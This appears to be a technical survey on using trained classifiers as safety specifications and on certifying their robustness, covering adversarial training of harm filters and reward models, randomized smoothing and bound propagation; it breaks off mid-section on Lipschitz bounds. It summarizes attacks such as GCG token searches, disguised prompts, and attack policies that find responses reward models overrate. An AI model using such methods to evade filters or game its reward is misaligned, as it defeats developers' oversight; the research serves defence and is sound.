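# Certifying the robustness of classifiers used as safety specifications

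## Classifiers as safety specifications and the terms used to judge them

A safety specification states which inputs, outputs or states of a system are acceptable. Engineers use it to check a finished system or to guide its development. For a lift controller, the specification can be a simple logical rule, such as "the doors stay closed while the cabin moves". Many important requirements for a chatbot or a self-driving car can't be written this way, because nobody has a formula for "this request is dangerous" or "there is a person in the road". Developers therefore train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, and use its output in place of a formula.

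Small, deliberate changes to an input can cause a classifier to mislabel it. Researchers have two main remedies. Adversarial training adds altered inputs to the training data so that the classifier makes fewer errors on them. A robustness certificate is a proof that the label stays the same under every change of a given kind and size. Both remedies were developed around ordinary image recognition, where an error affects only one label. An error in a classifier used as a specification has wider effects, because the classifier is used to judge other systems.

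### A prompt filter and a pedestrian detector

The first case is a filter in front of a language model. A harm classifier is a trained model that labels a prompt, response or state as harmful or safe. When it is placed before or after a language model, it is called a safety filter. Here, the classifier gives each prompt a score between 0 and 1, and the operator picks a threshold and blocks every prompt that scores above it. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Red-Teaming* that "harmful behavior" has no natural specification over strings of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads as units. For example, a list of forbidden words would block a crime novelist but let through anyone who rephrased a harmful request. Without such a specification, whatever the filter approves counts in practice as acceptable.

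The second case comes from driving. A plausible requirement is that the car must brake when a pedestrian appears in the front camera. "Brake" is easy to express, since it is one of the outputs of the driving network. "A pedestrian appears" would need a description, pixel by pixel, of every person in every coat, posture and light. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, make this argument about stop signs and add that anyone who could write the description would have no need of machine learning, because the description could itself be turned into a detector. Their way out is to train a second network, g, for the single task of recognizing the sign. With a pedestrian in place of the sign, the requirement on the driving network f becomes:

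if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate", for every camera image x.

This is an ordinary constraint on the outputs of two networks, and existing verification software can search for a proof of it or an image that violates it. Xie and colleagues built a prototype on one such program, Marabou, and tested it on networks for German traffic signs and handwritten digits, which are much simpler than a full driving system.

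The idea had precursors. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) studied a network from the carmaker Audi that computes the next waypoint and orientation for a vehicle to follow. They could not write a formula for the camera images a requirement covered, so they trained an "input property characterizer" that branches off the Audi network close to its output. This saves work, but the characterizer relies on the same internal features as the network being examined, so a flaw in those features can make both miss the same thing. Xie and colleagues instead advise training the specification network on different data, and preferably with a different architecture. They also imagine regulators or inspection bodies such as Germany's TÜV supplying reference networks. *Generate and Verify* (2020) trains a network to produce the image corresponding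 to a given physical configuration, so that engineers can state the requirement in terms of configurations. The method still relies on a learned network to generate the images.

### Checking against a classifier and optimizing against it

To check a system against a classifier is to take behaviour that came about for other reasons and see what label it gets. The classifier's errors still matter here. Suppose g misses a pedestrian in a dark coat. For that image the condition "g(x) = yes" is false, the requirement holds whatever the car does, and the software can return a perfectly valid proof for a car that drives on. The opposite error costs less. If g reports a pedestrian in an image of static and the car does not brake, the software returns the static as a counterexample, and an engineer can look at it and throw it away. (Xie and colleagues note that counterexamples to requirements over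 all inputs are often of this worthless kind.)

Optimizing is different because the classifier's output now influences which inputs it classifies. An optimizer is any process that searches for inputs or behaviour the classifier approves. It may use gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts an input in the direction that raises the approval score, or best-of-n selection, which generates n candidates and keeps the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, the score becomes the reward used to train a model. An optimizer's reachable inputs are those it can produce and present to the classifier.

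Suppose a hypothetical harm classifier misses one harmful response in 1,000. Someone who uses it to check a single harmful response runs a 0.1% risk of a miss. If a process instead generates harmful responses until one gets through, and the misses are independent, it succeeds within 1,000 attempts 63% of the time and within 5,000 attempts 99.3% of the time. The measured error rate is the same in both cases, but the risk is higher in the second because the process keeps choosing new inputs until the classifier misses one. Independence is a simplification, since real errors cluster, and a search that follows the gradient usually needs far fewer attempts than random sampling.

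The prompt filter is in both situations because its operator thinks of it as a check, while a user who rewords a refused request until it passes is optimizing against it. If the developer also uses the filter's score as a training reward, the language model is optimizing against it too. The effect is less obvious in the driving case, where a network trained to satisfy the requirement learns to brake where g reports a pedestrian but gets no training signal to brake where g misses one.

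### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Guaranteed safe AI, a proposal that David Dalrymple and colleagues published in May 2024, gives specifications their most ambitious role in AI safety. It has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. A safety specification defines, also mathematically, which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. For the car, the world model would cover how vehicles and people move, and the specification might limit the probability of hitting someone.

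A trained classifier meets the formal half of that description, because a neural network is a mathematical function that a verifier can take as input. The proof does not establish whether the classifier describes the right set of effects.

The thinking behind the 2024 proposal has since moved on, but not to a clear position on this point. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme called Safeguarded AI, which grew out of the same ideas. Dalrymple led it until recently, and Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, leads it now. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's programme thesis of May 2026, describes specifications as claims in probabilistic temporal logic (a notation for what must hold always, eventually or with a given probability) and as counterfactual queries. Her example is an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. Somebody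 still has to define "harmful outcome", and Ammann does not discuss whether a trained classifier may do so.

Ammann does allow learned networks to serve as certificates. For instance, a network can learn a function whose existence implies that a power grid stays stable, and a small trusted program can confirm that the function is valid with far less computation than finding it took. This is much safer than using a learned specification, because the program rejects a wrong certificate, whereas nothing further up would reject a wrong specification. Ammann observes that as proof search scales up, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which humans must therefore understand and audit. It is hard to see how a person would audit several million weights, so her thesis seems to count against learned specifications even though she never rules them out.

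In a 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, Dalrymple said the programme aims to keep an unsafe AI in a container, have it produce an artifact such as a piece of software, and release the artifact once the AI has proved that it meets stated criteria. In his account, the programme does not try to prove that the AI itself is safe. The artifact may include small neural networks, each for one task, so that people can check what they do. In an earlier interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he argued that feedback from a trusted proof-checking program is much harder to "reward hack" (score well on without doing the intended task), because the AI must prove correctness for all cases rather than just pass a set of tests. He is right about the proof, but if the criterion is a classifier, the proof only shows that the artifact is correct according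 to the classifier's labels, so an artifact that exploits the classifier's errors could still have a valid proof.

### Measuring changes to an input

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gives it a different, wrong label. The threat model defines "slightly" by specifying the set of input changes that a defence or proof covers. Other changes may still occur, but the defence comes with no guarantee against them.

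For images the usual threat model is a distance. An image is a long list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Write δ for the list of changes. Three measures of its size recur in this field:

- The l2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length of δ: square each change, add the squares, take the root.
- The l-infinity norm is the largest single change.
- The l0 norm is the number of entries that changed at all, by whatever amount.

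If four colour values change by 0.03, −0.04, 0 and 0, the l2 norm is 0.05, the l-infinity norm is 0.04 and the l0 norm is 2.

The choice of norm matters more than this toy case suggests. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Shifting every value by 4/255, which a person would barely notice, produces a change with an l-infinity norm under 0.016 and an l2 norm of about 6.1. Switching a single value from 0 to 1 produces a change of size 1 in both norms. A proof that covers all changes up to l2 size 1 therefore covers the switched value but not the faint change to the whole image, while a proof for l-infinity size 4/255 covers the faint change but not the switched value. Neither proof is likely to cover a slight rotation of the camera, a point that Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) make in *Position* about geometric changes in general.

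A token either changes or stays the same, so researchers measure a change to text by counting the tokens changed, which is the l0 norm again. Attackers often insert tokens instead of replacing them, and inserting one token at the start shifts the position of all the others. A threat model for text therefore has to specify which edits it counts. Under the natural count, appending a string of 20 tokens to a prompt is a change of size 20. A deeper difficulty is that changing one word can change the correct label. A good filter should label "How do I defuse a bomb?" and "How do I build a bomb?" differently. Kezins and colleagues say that defining a tractable and meaningful neighbourhood in token space, a counterpart to the small ball around an image, is an open problem.

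### Certificates and certified accuracy

Testers who attack a filter and fail have learned that those attacks fail. A robustness certificate goes further. Write F(x) for the label that the classifier gives to input x. A certificate of radius r at x is a proof that

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ whose distance from x is at most r.

The certified radius at x is the largest r for which the proof succeeds. It is usually smaller than the distance to the nearest input with a different label, because proof methods are conservative. Some methods establish the result only with a stated high probability. A certificate may also be one-sided, guaranteeing only that a harmful label is kept. This suits prompt filters, because an operator wants "build a bomb" to stay blocked when somebody pads it with nonsense, but does not want every neighbour of a safe prompt to pass.

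Robustness came into use in neural network verification partly because complete formal specifications were lacking. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017) notes that tasks such as reading handwritten digits have no such specification, and instead uses a requirement that can be stated: images close to a given example should get that example's correct label. The trained classifier in the pedestrian case is another substitute for the missing specification, so certifying its robustness means applying the first substitute to the second.

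Each certificate covers one input, so researchers summarize a classifier by its certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that it labels correctly with a certified radius at least as large as a stated value. Here are ten invented camera images with l2 certificates.

| Image | Truth | Classifier's label | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pedestrian | pedestrian | 1.2 |
| 2 | pedestrian | pedestrian | 0.8 |
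| 3 | pedestrian | pedestrian | 0.6 |
| 4 | pedestrian | pedestrian | 0.1 |
| 5 | pedestrian | clear | 0.7 |
| 6 | clear | clear | 1.5 |
| 7 | clear | clear | 0.9 |
| 8 | clear | clear | 0.4 |
| 9 | clear | clear | none |
| 10 | clear | pedestrian | 0.3 |

The classifier gets eight of the ten images right, so its plain accuracy is 80%. At radius 0.25, images 4 and 9 no longer count, and certified accuracy is 60%. At 0.5, image 8 no longer counts either, and it falls to 50%. At 1.0, only images 1 and 6 still count, and it is 20%. A certified accuracy is therefore meaningful only when its radius and norm are given.

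Image 10 is a false positive, a safe input labelled harmful, which here means the car brakes when no pedestrian is there. Image 5 is a false negative, a harmful input labelled safe, which here means the classifier misses a pedestrian. Each error occurs in one of five possible cases, so both rates are 20%. The consequences are far from equal, but certified accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two errors. With a one-sided certificate, certified accuracy is often reported on harmful inputs alone. The false-positive rate must then be reported too, because a filter can keep every harmful input labelled harmful by blocking nearly everything.

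Image 5 is misclassified but also has a certificate, with a larger radius than image 3's, because a certificate shows that a label is stable, not that it is correct. The error is visible in the table because someone recorded the true label for each image. In practice, a classifier is used as a specification because nobody has the truth in a form that a machine can consult. An optimizer may also be choosing the classifier's inputs. Does robustness make such a classifier fit to be a specification?

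## Adversarial training of harm classifiers and reward models

Adversarial training is the simpler and more common of the two remedies. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) calls it an industry-standard approach.

### The objective and one training step

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, θ, to make the average loss small. The loss L is a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct label y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put a second optimization inside the first:

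min over θ of the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the threat model, such as all changes with l-infinity norm at most ε. The inner maximum is the highest loss that an allowed change to one input can cause. The outer minimum is taken over the weights, to make this worst-case loss as small as possible on average.

Their experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, used ε = 8 on the usual colour scale from 0 to 255. One training step goes like this:

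1. Take a training image and add a random change within the allowed range.
2. Hold the weights fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and move every colour value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Pull any value that is now more than 8 away from the original back to 8. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the image has moved seven times.
4. Compute the loss on the altered image with the original, correct label, and change the weights to reduce it.

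Steps 2 and 3 are called projected gradient descent, or PGD. Step 4 treats the altered image as fixed, although different weights would have a different worst image. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the loss is smooth and the search has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds for these networks, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge. They rely instead on the observation that the loss on altered images fell steadily during training.

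The quality of the inner search matters a great deal. When they replaced PGD with a single large step, the network overfitted to the narrow set of changes that this produces and had no resistance to PGD. With PGD, an ordinary network design for handwritten digits kept 89.3% accuracy under their strongest attack at ε = 0.3 (on a scale from 0 to 1), whereas the same design without adversarial training fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under a one-step attack. The photographs were harder. Accuracy there was 45.8% under attack and 87.3% on unaltered images, against 95.2% after ordinary training. (Adversarial training also changes a classifier's input gradients, which begin to show features that people recognize.)

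### Searching over text

Nobody can move the word "bomb" by 2 in the direction that raises the loss. Developers of text classifiers have three ways around this.

Developers can find adversarial inputs for training by searching over tokens. The best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the gradient to shortlist promising token substitutions, runs the model on them, keeps the best one and repeats. Every candidate requires a pass through the model. It takes less compute to run projected gradient descent (PGD) on the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model converts its tokens, or on the activations of a later layer. The altered numbers usually correspond to no real token, so the classifier trains partly on inputs that nobody could type. A program or another language model can also rewrite the whole text. This produces paraphrases and disguised text that the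 number of changed tokens doesn't describe well, but somebody has to check that the original label still applies.

He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, compared the first two options. Their tasks were sentiment, spam and password matching rather than harm. These are the figures for Llama-3.1-8B as a classifier of film reviews:

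| Where the training search runs | Success rate of GCG afterwards | Computation per training step (trillion operations) |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 97% | – |
| Tokens | 58% | 3,750 |
| Embeddings | 8% | 185 |
| Hidden layer | 2% | 167 |

The token search might have done better with more rounds, and on a smaller model, Pythia-1.4B, it matched the embedding search at 19%. But the embedding search clearly needed less compute.

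### Harm classifiers

Howe and colleagues used the compute-intensive token search to attack the current classifier in each round of training. They added 200 altered texts per round to a pool, then trained the classifier on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. After five rounds, attack success on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%.

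One of the tasks, Harmless, is based on human judgements of which of two responses is less harmful, so it resembles a safety filter's job. Even the largest model labelled only about 71% of the unaltered examples correctly. Attack success counts only inputs that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, so a classifier can score very well on this measure and still mislabel more than a quarter of ordinary inputs.

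Howe and colleagues also compared the computation needed for attack and defence. On the spam task, when the defender doubles the computation for adversarial training, an attacker can maintain a 2% success rate by less than doubling the computation for the attack. The attacker's advantage shrinks as models get larger, and Howe and colleagues think defence could eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues, though this extrapolates from models of up to 12 billion parameters.

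In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) train an existing filter, Qwen3Guard, on rewritten prompts. A program disguises each training prompt while preserving its intent. It stops at the first disguise that the filter mislabels, or keeps the last one if it runs out of attempts. Training gives equal weight to the disguised and plain versions.

The program also disguises harmless prompts, which is sensible because a filter that saw disguises only on harmful prompts could learn that any elaborate framing means harm, and would then block the crime novelist again. The finished filter caught 95.0% of harmful prompts on average over nine benchmarks and passed nearly all the harmless prompts in six ordinary datasets. That is a good result for a check, but at that catch rate, a user who keeps rewording a refused request would have an even chance of getting through within about 14 independent attempts.

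The gains from adversarial training depend on the data. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) reports results for toxicity classifiers built on BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models. On one dataset, ToxiGen, training on one altered example for every three clean ones raised accuracy on altered text by 45.3 and 58.9 percentage points. On another, Jigsaw, the same mix lowered accuracy on clean text by 6.1 and 10.9 points, and a gradient-based form of adversarial training failed completely. *ShieldGemma 2* (Zeng, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to images, describing a harm classifier with 4 billion parameters whose training data include images that a pipeline generated to be difficult.

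### Reward models trained against an attacker

A reward model gives a response a score instead of a label. Developers use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a chatbot towards responses that people prefer. The reward model R learns from pairs of responses to a prompt x, one preferred (y₁) and one rejected (y₂), by minimizing

−log σ( R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂) )

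where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the preferred response scores well above the rejected one. In RLHF, the chatbot under training, or "policy", is the optimizer, and it will find responses that the reward model overrates.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, look for those responses beforehand by training a separate attack policy. The difficulty is that a useful example must score high and also be bad, and no human is on hand to say which responses are bad. They therefore use a second reward model, R₂, as a rough judge of the target, R₁. The attack policy receives

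- R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y), if R₁(x, y) is above a threshold T(x);
- R₁(x, y) − C, otherwise.

T(x) is the average score that R₁ gives to an ordinary model's responses to the same prompt. C is a constant that makes the second case always worse than the first. Both reward models' scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The experiments used large values of λ (8, 10 and 12).

As an invented example, suppose response A scores 4 from R₁ and 1 from R₂, while response B scores 0.5 and −2. The plain difference R₁ − R₂ favours A, by 3 to 2.5, although both models rate A as good. When R₂'s score is weighted by λ = 10, A's reward is −6 and B's is 20.5, so the attack policy learns to write responses like B, which R₂ rates as very bad.

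Bukharin and colleagues then keep only the responses that exceed the threshold and whose weighted disagreement is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses. They pair each of these, as the rejected response, with an above-average ordinary response as the preferred one. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data and train a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds of this, the attack no longer succeeded.

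The attack was tested in a synthetic setup where a large reward model stands in for human judgement. The large model relabels a preference dataset used to train two smaller reward models, and its scores give the "true" quality of any response. Under a strict definition, an attack succeeds if the target model scores the response above average while its true quality is more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. The attack policy succeeded on all the test prompts, while running ordinary RLHF for too long succeeded 1.3% of the time and swapping words for synonyms never succeeded. The attack depends on both the threshold and the large λ. On the training prompts, weighting the two models equally cut the success rate from 93% to 16%, and removing the threshold cut it to zero.

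The real setup targeted three leading reward models, with human annotators and two language models as judges of whether the response was truly worse:

| Target | Humans | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The 24% is far below the "over 80%" that Bukharin and colleagues give as their headline figure. They point out that a language model judge may overrate the same bad responses, which makes the human column the most informative, though it rests on only four annotators. The three targets had different weaknesses. One overrated responses that merely repeated the prompt, another overrated long responses with gibberish in the middle, and the third overrated responses without punctuation. Attacks on one model mostly failed on the others.

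To measure the effect on later reinforcement learning, they trained 8-billion-parameter reward models with and without the extra pairs, then trained chatbots on each. With the adversarially trained reward model, the chatbot kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps. In the synthetic setup, its best quality rose only slightly, and the main benefit was that quality did not collapse as training continued. Two rounds of adversarial training raised total compute from 224 to 672 GPU-hours. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the final chatbot worse, possibly because the examples were too similar.

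R₂ is the weak point because it may overrate the same bad responses as the other reward model. The attack policy then gets a low reward for those responses and isn't trained to produce them, although RLHF would still reward a chatbot for them. Cheng and colleagues' characterizer had a similar problem, because it shared features with the network being examined. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) describes a search that needs less compute, in which the reward model itself steers text generation towards its own failures. The resulting examples, amounting to 5% of the training data, are then used in training. The paper explicitly does not claim universal robustness, for instance to paraphrases in different styles.

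### Changes outside the training

Adversarial training makes a classifier robust to particular changes to its input, and that robustness does not always extend to other changes. Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier stayed robust to perturbations up to the ε of 0.3 used in training, but its accuracy dropped sharply at slightly larger values. Howe and colleagues trained classifiers against altered tokens at the end of a text. Large models kept most of their robustness when the altered tokens were moved to a point 90% of the way through the text, but no size of model reliably did when the tokens were at the start.

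Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested this most systematically in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. They trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter reward model on different changes to the text and attacked each version in four ways. In the first three columns below, the attacker edits a rejected response until it outscores the preferred one. In the last, the attacker inserts an unrelated sentence into the preferred response and succeeds if the response's score rises at all.

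| Training | Typos and word shuffles | Gradient-guided token swaps | Natural-sounding word swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Typos and shuffles | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Token swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Embeddings | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| All four | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

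Natural-sounding swaps, which none of the training included, succeeded at least 96% of the time regardless of the training used. The combined version still raised the average number of edits the attacker needed from 49 to 83. Embedding training did much worse than in He and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because Tamber and colleagues took only one gradient step per example.

Partial robustness still produced a small improvement in RLHF. A language-model judge preferred chatbots trained on the combined reward model to those trained on the ordinary one by 46.3% to 42.6% in one setting and 46.1% to 39.9% in another, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

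Other tests show similarly uneven performance. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on 1,203 pairs covering 13 patterns of reward hacking and found that they failed severely on some patterns. It proposes editing a model's final scoring layer, without further training, to make the model less sensitive to those patterns. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten safety filters. The best overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, from the family that Qi and colleagues built on, was 91.0% accurate on prompts from public benchmarks but 33.8% accurate on new ones. Young suspects that the benchmark prompts had leaked into the training data.

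A classifier can fail even when no one attacks it. Some toxicity classifiers take their input from a separate embedding model, and *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) finds that small updates to that model can break them without any visible warning. It recommends retraining the classifier after every update.

### Measured and worst-case robustness

Each percentage under attack in this section comes from a search that tried only some of the allowed changes and may have missed an error. Worst-case accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly under every change in the threat model. For the same test inputs and threat model, therefore,

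certified accuracy ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy measured under attack.

Mądry and colleagues measured their digit classifier's accuracy as 93.2% against a PGD attack with 40 steps from one starting point, and 89.3% against one with 100 steps and 20 starting points. The network and the threat model were the same both times, so the first figure was too high, and the second may be as well.

The same gap exists during training. If the inner search could find the true maximum, a small enough training loss would guarantee robustness on the training inputs. PGD may find a lower value, and the weights then adapt to the changes it found. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 starting points on each of several images and never saw an outlier in the final loss, which is good evidence that gradient methods will not do much better. They concede that isolated, far worse changes could still exist.

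For text, testing a defence with an attack that ignores it can greatly overstate its robustness. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, used 50 harmful prompts to attack chatbots behind various defences, including a filter that rejects improbable-looking text. An attack optimized against the chatbot alone got past this defence 8.0% of the time. When the attack also took the filter into account, its success rate rose to 88.0% with the same number of steps and 99.3% with five times as many.

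A weaker attack can also expose failures that a stronger one misses. On Qwen-2.5-3B, He and colleagues' lightweight version of adversarial training held GCG to a 26% success rate, but random tokens succeeded 38% of the time. Human testing can also miss attacks, even at the scale of *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which reports robustness to universal jailbreaks (prompting strategies that work across many harmful requests) over thousands of hours of attempts.

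Chen and colleagues' strongest attack reduced nearly all the non-random defences to about 0%. Defences that randomly alter the prompt still scored between 62% and 88%, but they do not believe those figures. The attacker could add 20 tokens, which is enough to make a safety detector classify a harmful request as harmless. They argue that the randomness obstructs the search for errors but leaves many of the errors in place. They therefore compute certificates for the randomised defences, because certificates do not depend on how well anyone searches.

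## Certificates for images and other continuous inputs

A certificate has to account for every change in the threat model, and even a single image allows far too many to try one by one. In principle, software can still give an exact answer by encoding the network and the allowed changes as a system of constraints, then either proving that no change alters the label or finding one that does. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) calls such a program a complete certifier. The problem is NP-complete, so every known algorithm can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Complete certifiers therefore scale poorly to modern networks.

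Practical certificates come from incomplete certifiers, which sometimes fail to certify an image that is in fact robust. Those for images rely on pixel values being continuous, so that it makes sense to add a little noise to a value, give it a range or ask how fast a score changes with it. (Smoothing has a counterpart for prompts that changes tokens at random instead of adding noise.)

### Randomized smoothing

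Randomized smoothing replaces the base classifier f with a vote. The smoothed classifier g gives an image x the label that f would most often give to noisy copies of x. Each copy adds to every colour value an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the label of g stays the same for every change with an l2 norm below

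R = (σ/2) × ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) )

Here pA is the probability that f gives a noisy copy the winning label, and pB is the probability that f gives it the runner-up label. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a normal variable falls with probability p. For instance, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326.

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it:

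1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh copies and count how many get the candidate label.
3. Calculate from the count a lower bound on pA that holds with 99.9% confidence, and use 1 minus this bound as the upper bound on pB.
4. If the lower bound on pA is above 0.5, return the label and R. Otherwise abstain.

Suppose σ = 0.5 and f labels 99,100 of the 100,000 copies of a street scene "pedestrian". The lower bound on pA is then about 0.99 and the upper bound on pB about 0.01, so

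R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16

No change with an l2 norm below 1.16 can change the smoothed classifier's output from "pedestrian" to "clear". This radius depends heavily on how lopsided the vote is. It would be 0.64 at pA = 0.9 and only 0.13 at pA = 0.6. The noise has a typical l2 norm of about 194 on a 224 by 224 pixel image, far larger than any change the certificate covers. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the noise drowns out the small deliberate change.

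### Why the radius holds for any base classifier

The only information about f that the proof uses is the two probabilities. With two labels, we know that f assigns the label "pedestrian" to a share pA of the cloud of noisy copies around x. An attacker moves the image by δ, which moves the centre of the cloud to x + δ. Since f could be any classifier with this share around x, Cohen and colleagues look for the worst one to check whether more than half of the shifted cloud still gets the label "pedestrian".

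To find it, compare the two clouds at each possible noisy image z. The likelihood ratio is the density of the shifted cloud at z divided by the density of the original cloud there. The worst classifier answers "pedestrian" on the images with the lowest ratios, because these are common in the original cloud and rare in the shifted one, and it adds images in order of rising ratio until they make up the share pA. (The Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics rests on the same reasoning.) For Gaussian noise the ratio is

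exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) )

This depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ and assigns "pedestrian" to the side containing x. The boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x, because at that distance the near side contains exactly a share pA of the original cloud.

Moving the centre by ‖δ‖ towards the boundary leaves a distance of σΦ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖. If ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(pA), this distance is positive, so more than half of the shifted cloud still lies on the "pedestrian" side and the label stays the same. This bound is the formula for R with pB = 1 − pA. Nobody can prove a larger radius from the same two probabilities, because f might be this classifier with a flat boundary, for which the label changes just beyond R.

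### The cost of sampling

Even a unanimous vote certifies only a limited radius. With σ = 0.5 and 99.9% confidence, a unanimous vote of 100 copies certifies a radius of 0.75, 10,000 copies certify 1.60, and 100,000 certify 1.91. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of images in 1,000 classes. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time for all 50,000 validation images at more than 1,500 GPU-hours. Mangal and colleagues note that researchers typically test on 1% of these images.

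Predicting a label without certifying a radius takes much less computation. Cohen and colleagues did this in 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the procedure abstained on 12% of ordinary images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can also force abstentions inside the certified radius by moving the image to a point where the vote is nearly tied. The certificate rules out a wrong majority there, but a finite sample may not show which label has the majority.

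To avoid most of the sampling, *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote and corrects its predictions with conformal calibration, a statistical technique that uses a sample of test cases. The usual form of this technique assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the calibration sample. An optimizer that searches for inputs breaks that assumption, whereas Cohen and colleagues' guarantee holds for any image, however it was chosen.

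### Interval and linear bounds

Interval bound propagation involves no sampling. It starts from the range of each input value and works out a range for every neuron, layer by layer, until it reaches the final score. Here is a network with two inputs, a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = max(0, a + b)

h₂ = max(0, a − b)

score = h₁ − h₂ − 0.2

The function max(0, ·), called a ReLU, is among the most common activation functions. A positive score means "pedestrian", and the score at these inputs is 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6. Under a threat model of l-infinity size 0.2, each input can change by up to 0.2.

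1. a lies between 0.4 and 0.8, and b between 0.2 and 0.6.
2. a + b lies between 0.6 and 1.4, and so does h₁.
3. a − b lies between −0.2 and 0.6, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.6.
4. The lowest h₁ and the highest h₂ together give a score of 0.6 − 0.6 − 0.2 = −0.2.

The bound is negative, so there is no certificate, but the label is stable because the true minimum is 0.2. The bounds loosened in step 4 because intervals don't track the connection between the neurons. That step combined h₁ = 0.6, which requires a = 0.4, with h₂ = 0.6, which requires a = 0.8, and no image has both values of a.

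Linear bound propagation, a form of convex relaxation, preserves much of it by bounding each neuron with a linear function of the inputs. Here h₁ equals a + b over the whole range, since the sum never becomes negative. The other neuron has a kink at zero, so the method uses a straight line that meets h₂ at both ends of the range and lies above it in between:

h₂ ≤ 0.75(a − b) + 0.15

Putting this into the score gives

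score ≥ (a + b) − 0.75(a − b) − 0.15 − 0.2 = 0.25a + 1.75b − 0.35

The right-hand side has a minimum of 0.1, at a = 0.4 and b = 0.2, which is positive, so the image has a certificate. The bound is 0.1 below the true minimum because the straight line lies above the kink. If the network subtracted 0.35 instead of 0.2, the true minimum would be 0.05 but the linear bound would be −0.05, so the method would fail to certify the image even though it is robust.

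In a deep network, each layer starts from the loosened bounds of the layer before, so the bounds get looser with each layer. Developers counter this by adding a term to the training loss that penalizes wide bounds, as Cullen and colleagues describe. The penalty can weaken the network. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2018 report by Wong and colleagues in which training for a related method typically drove many of the network's weights to exactly zero.

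### Lipschitz bounds and abstention

Bound propagation has to start again for every image. A global Lipschitz bound is a single number for the whole network. Write s(x) for the list of scores that the network gives to image x, one per label. The network has Lipschitz constant L if, for every pair of images,

‖s(x) − s(x′)‖ ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

where both norms are l2. The label can change only when the runner-up overtakes the winner, so the margin between their scores gives a certified radius:

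radius = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 × L)

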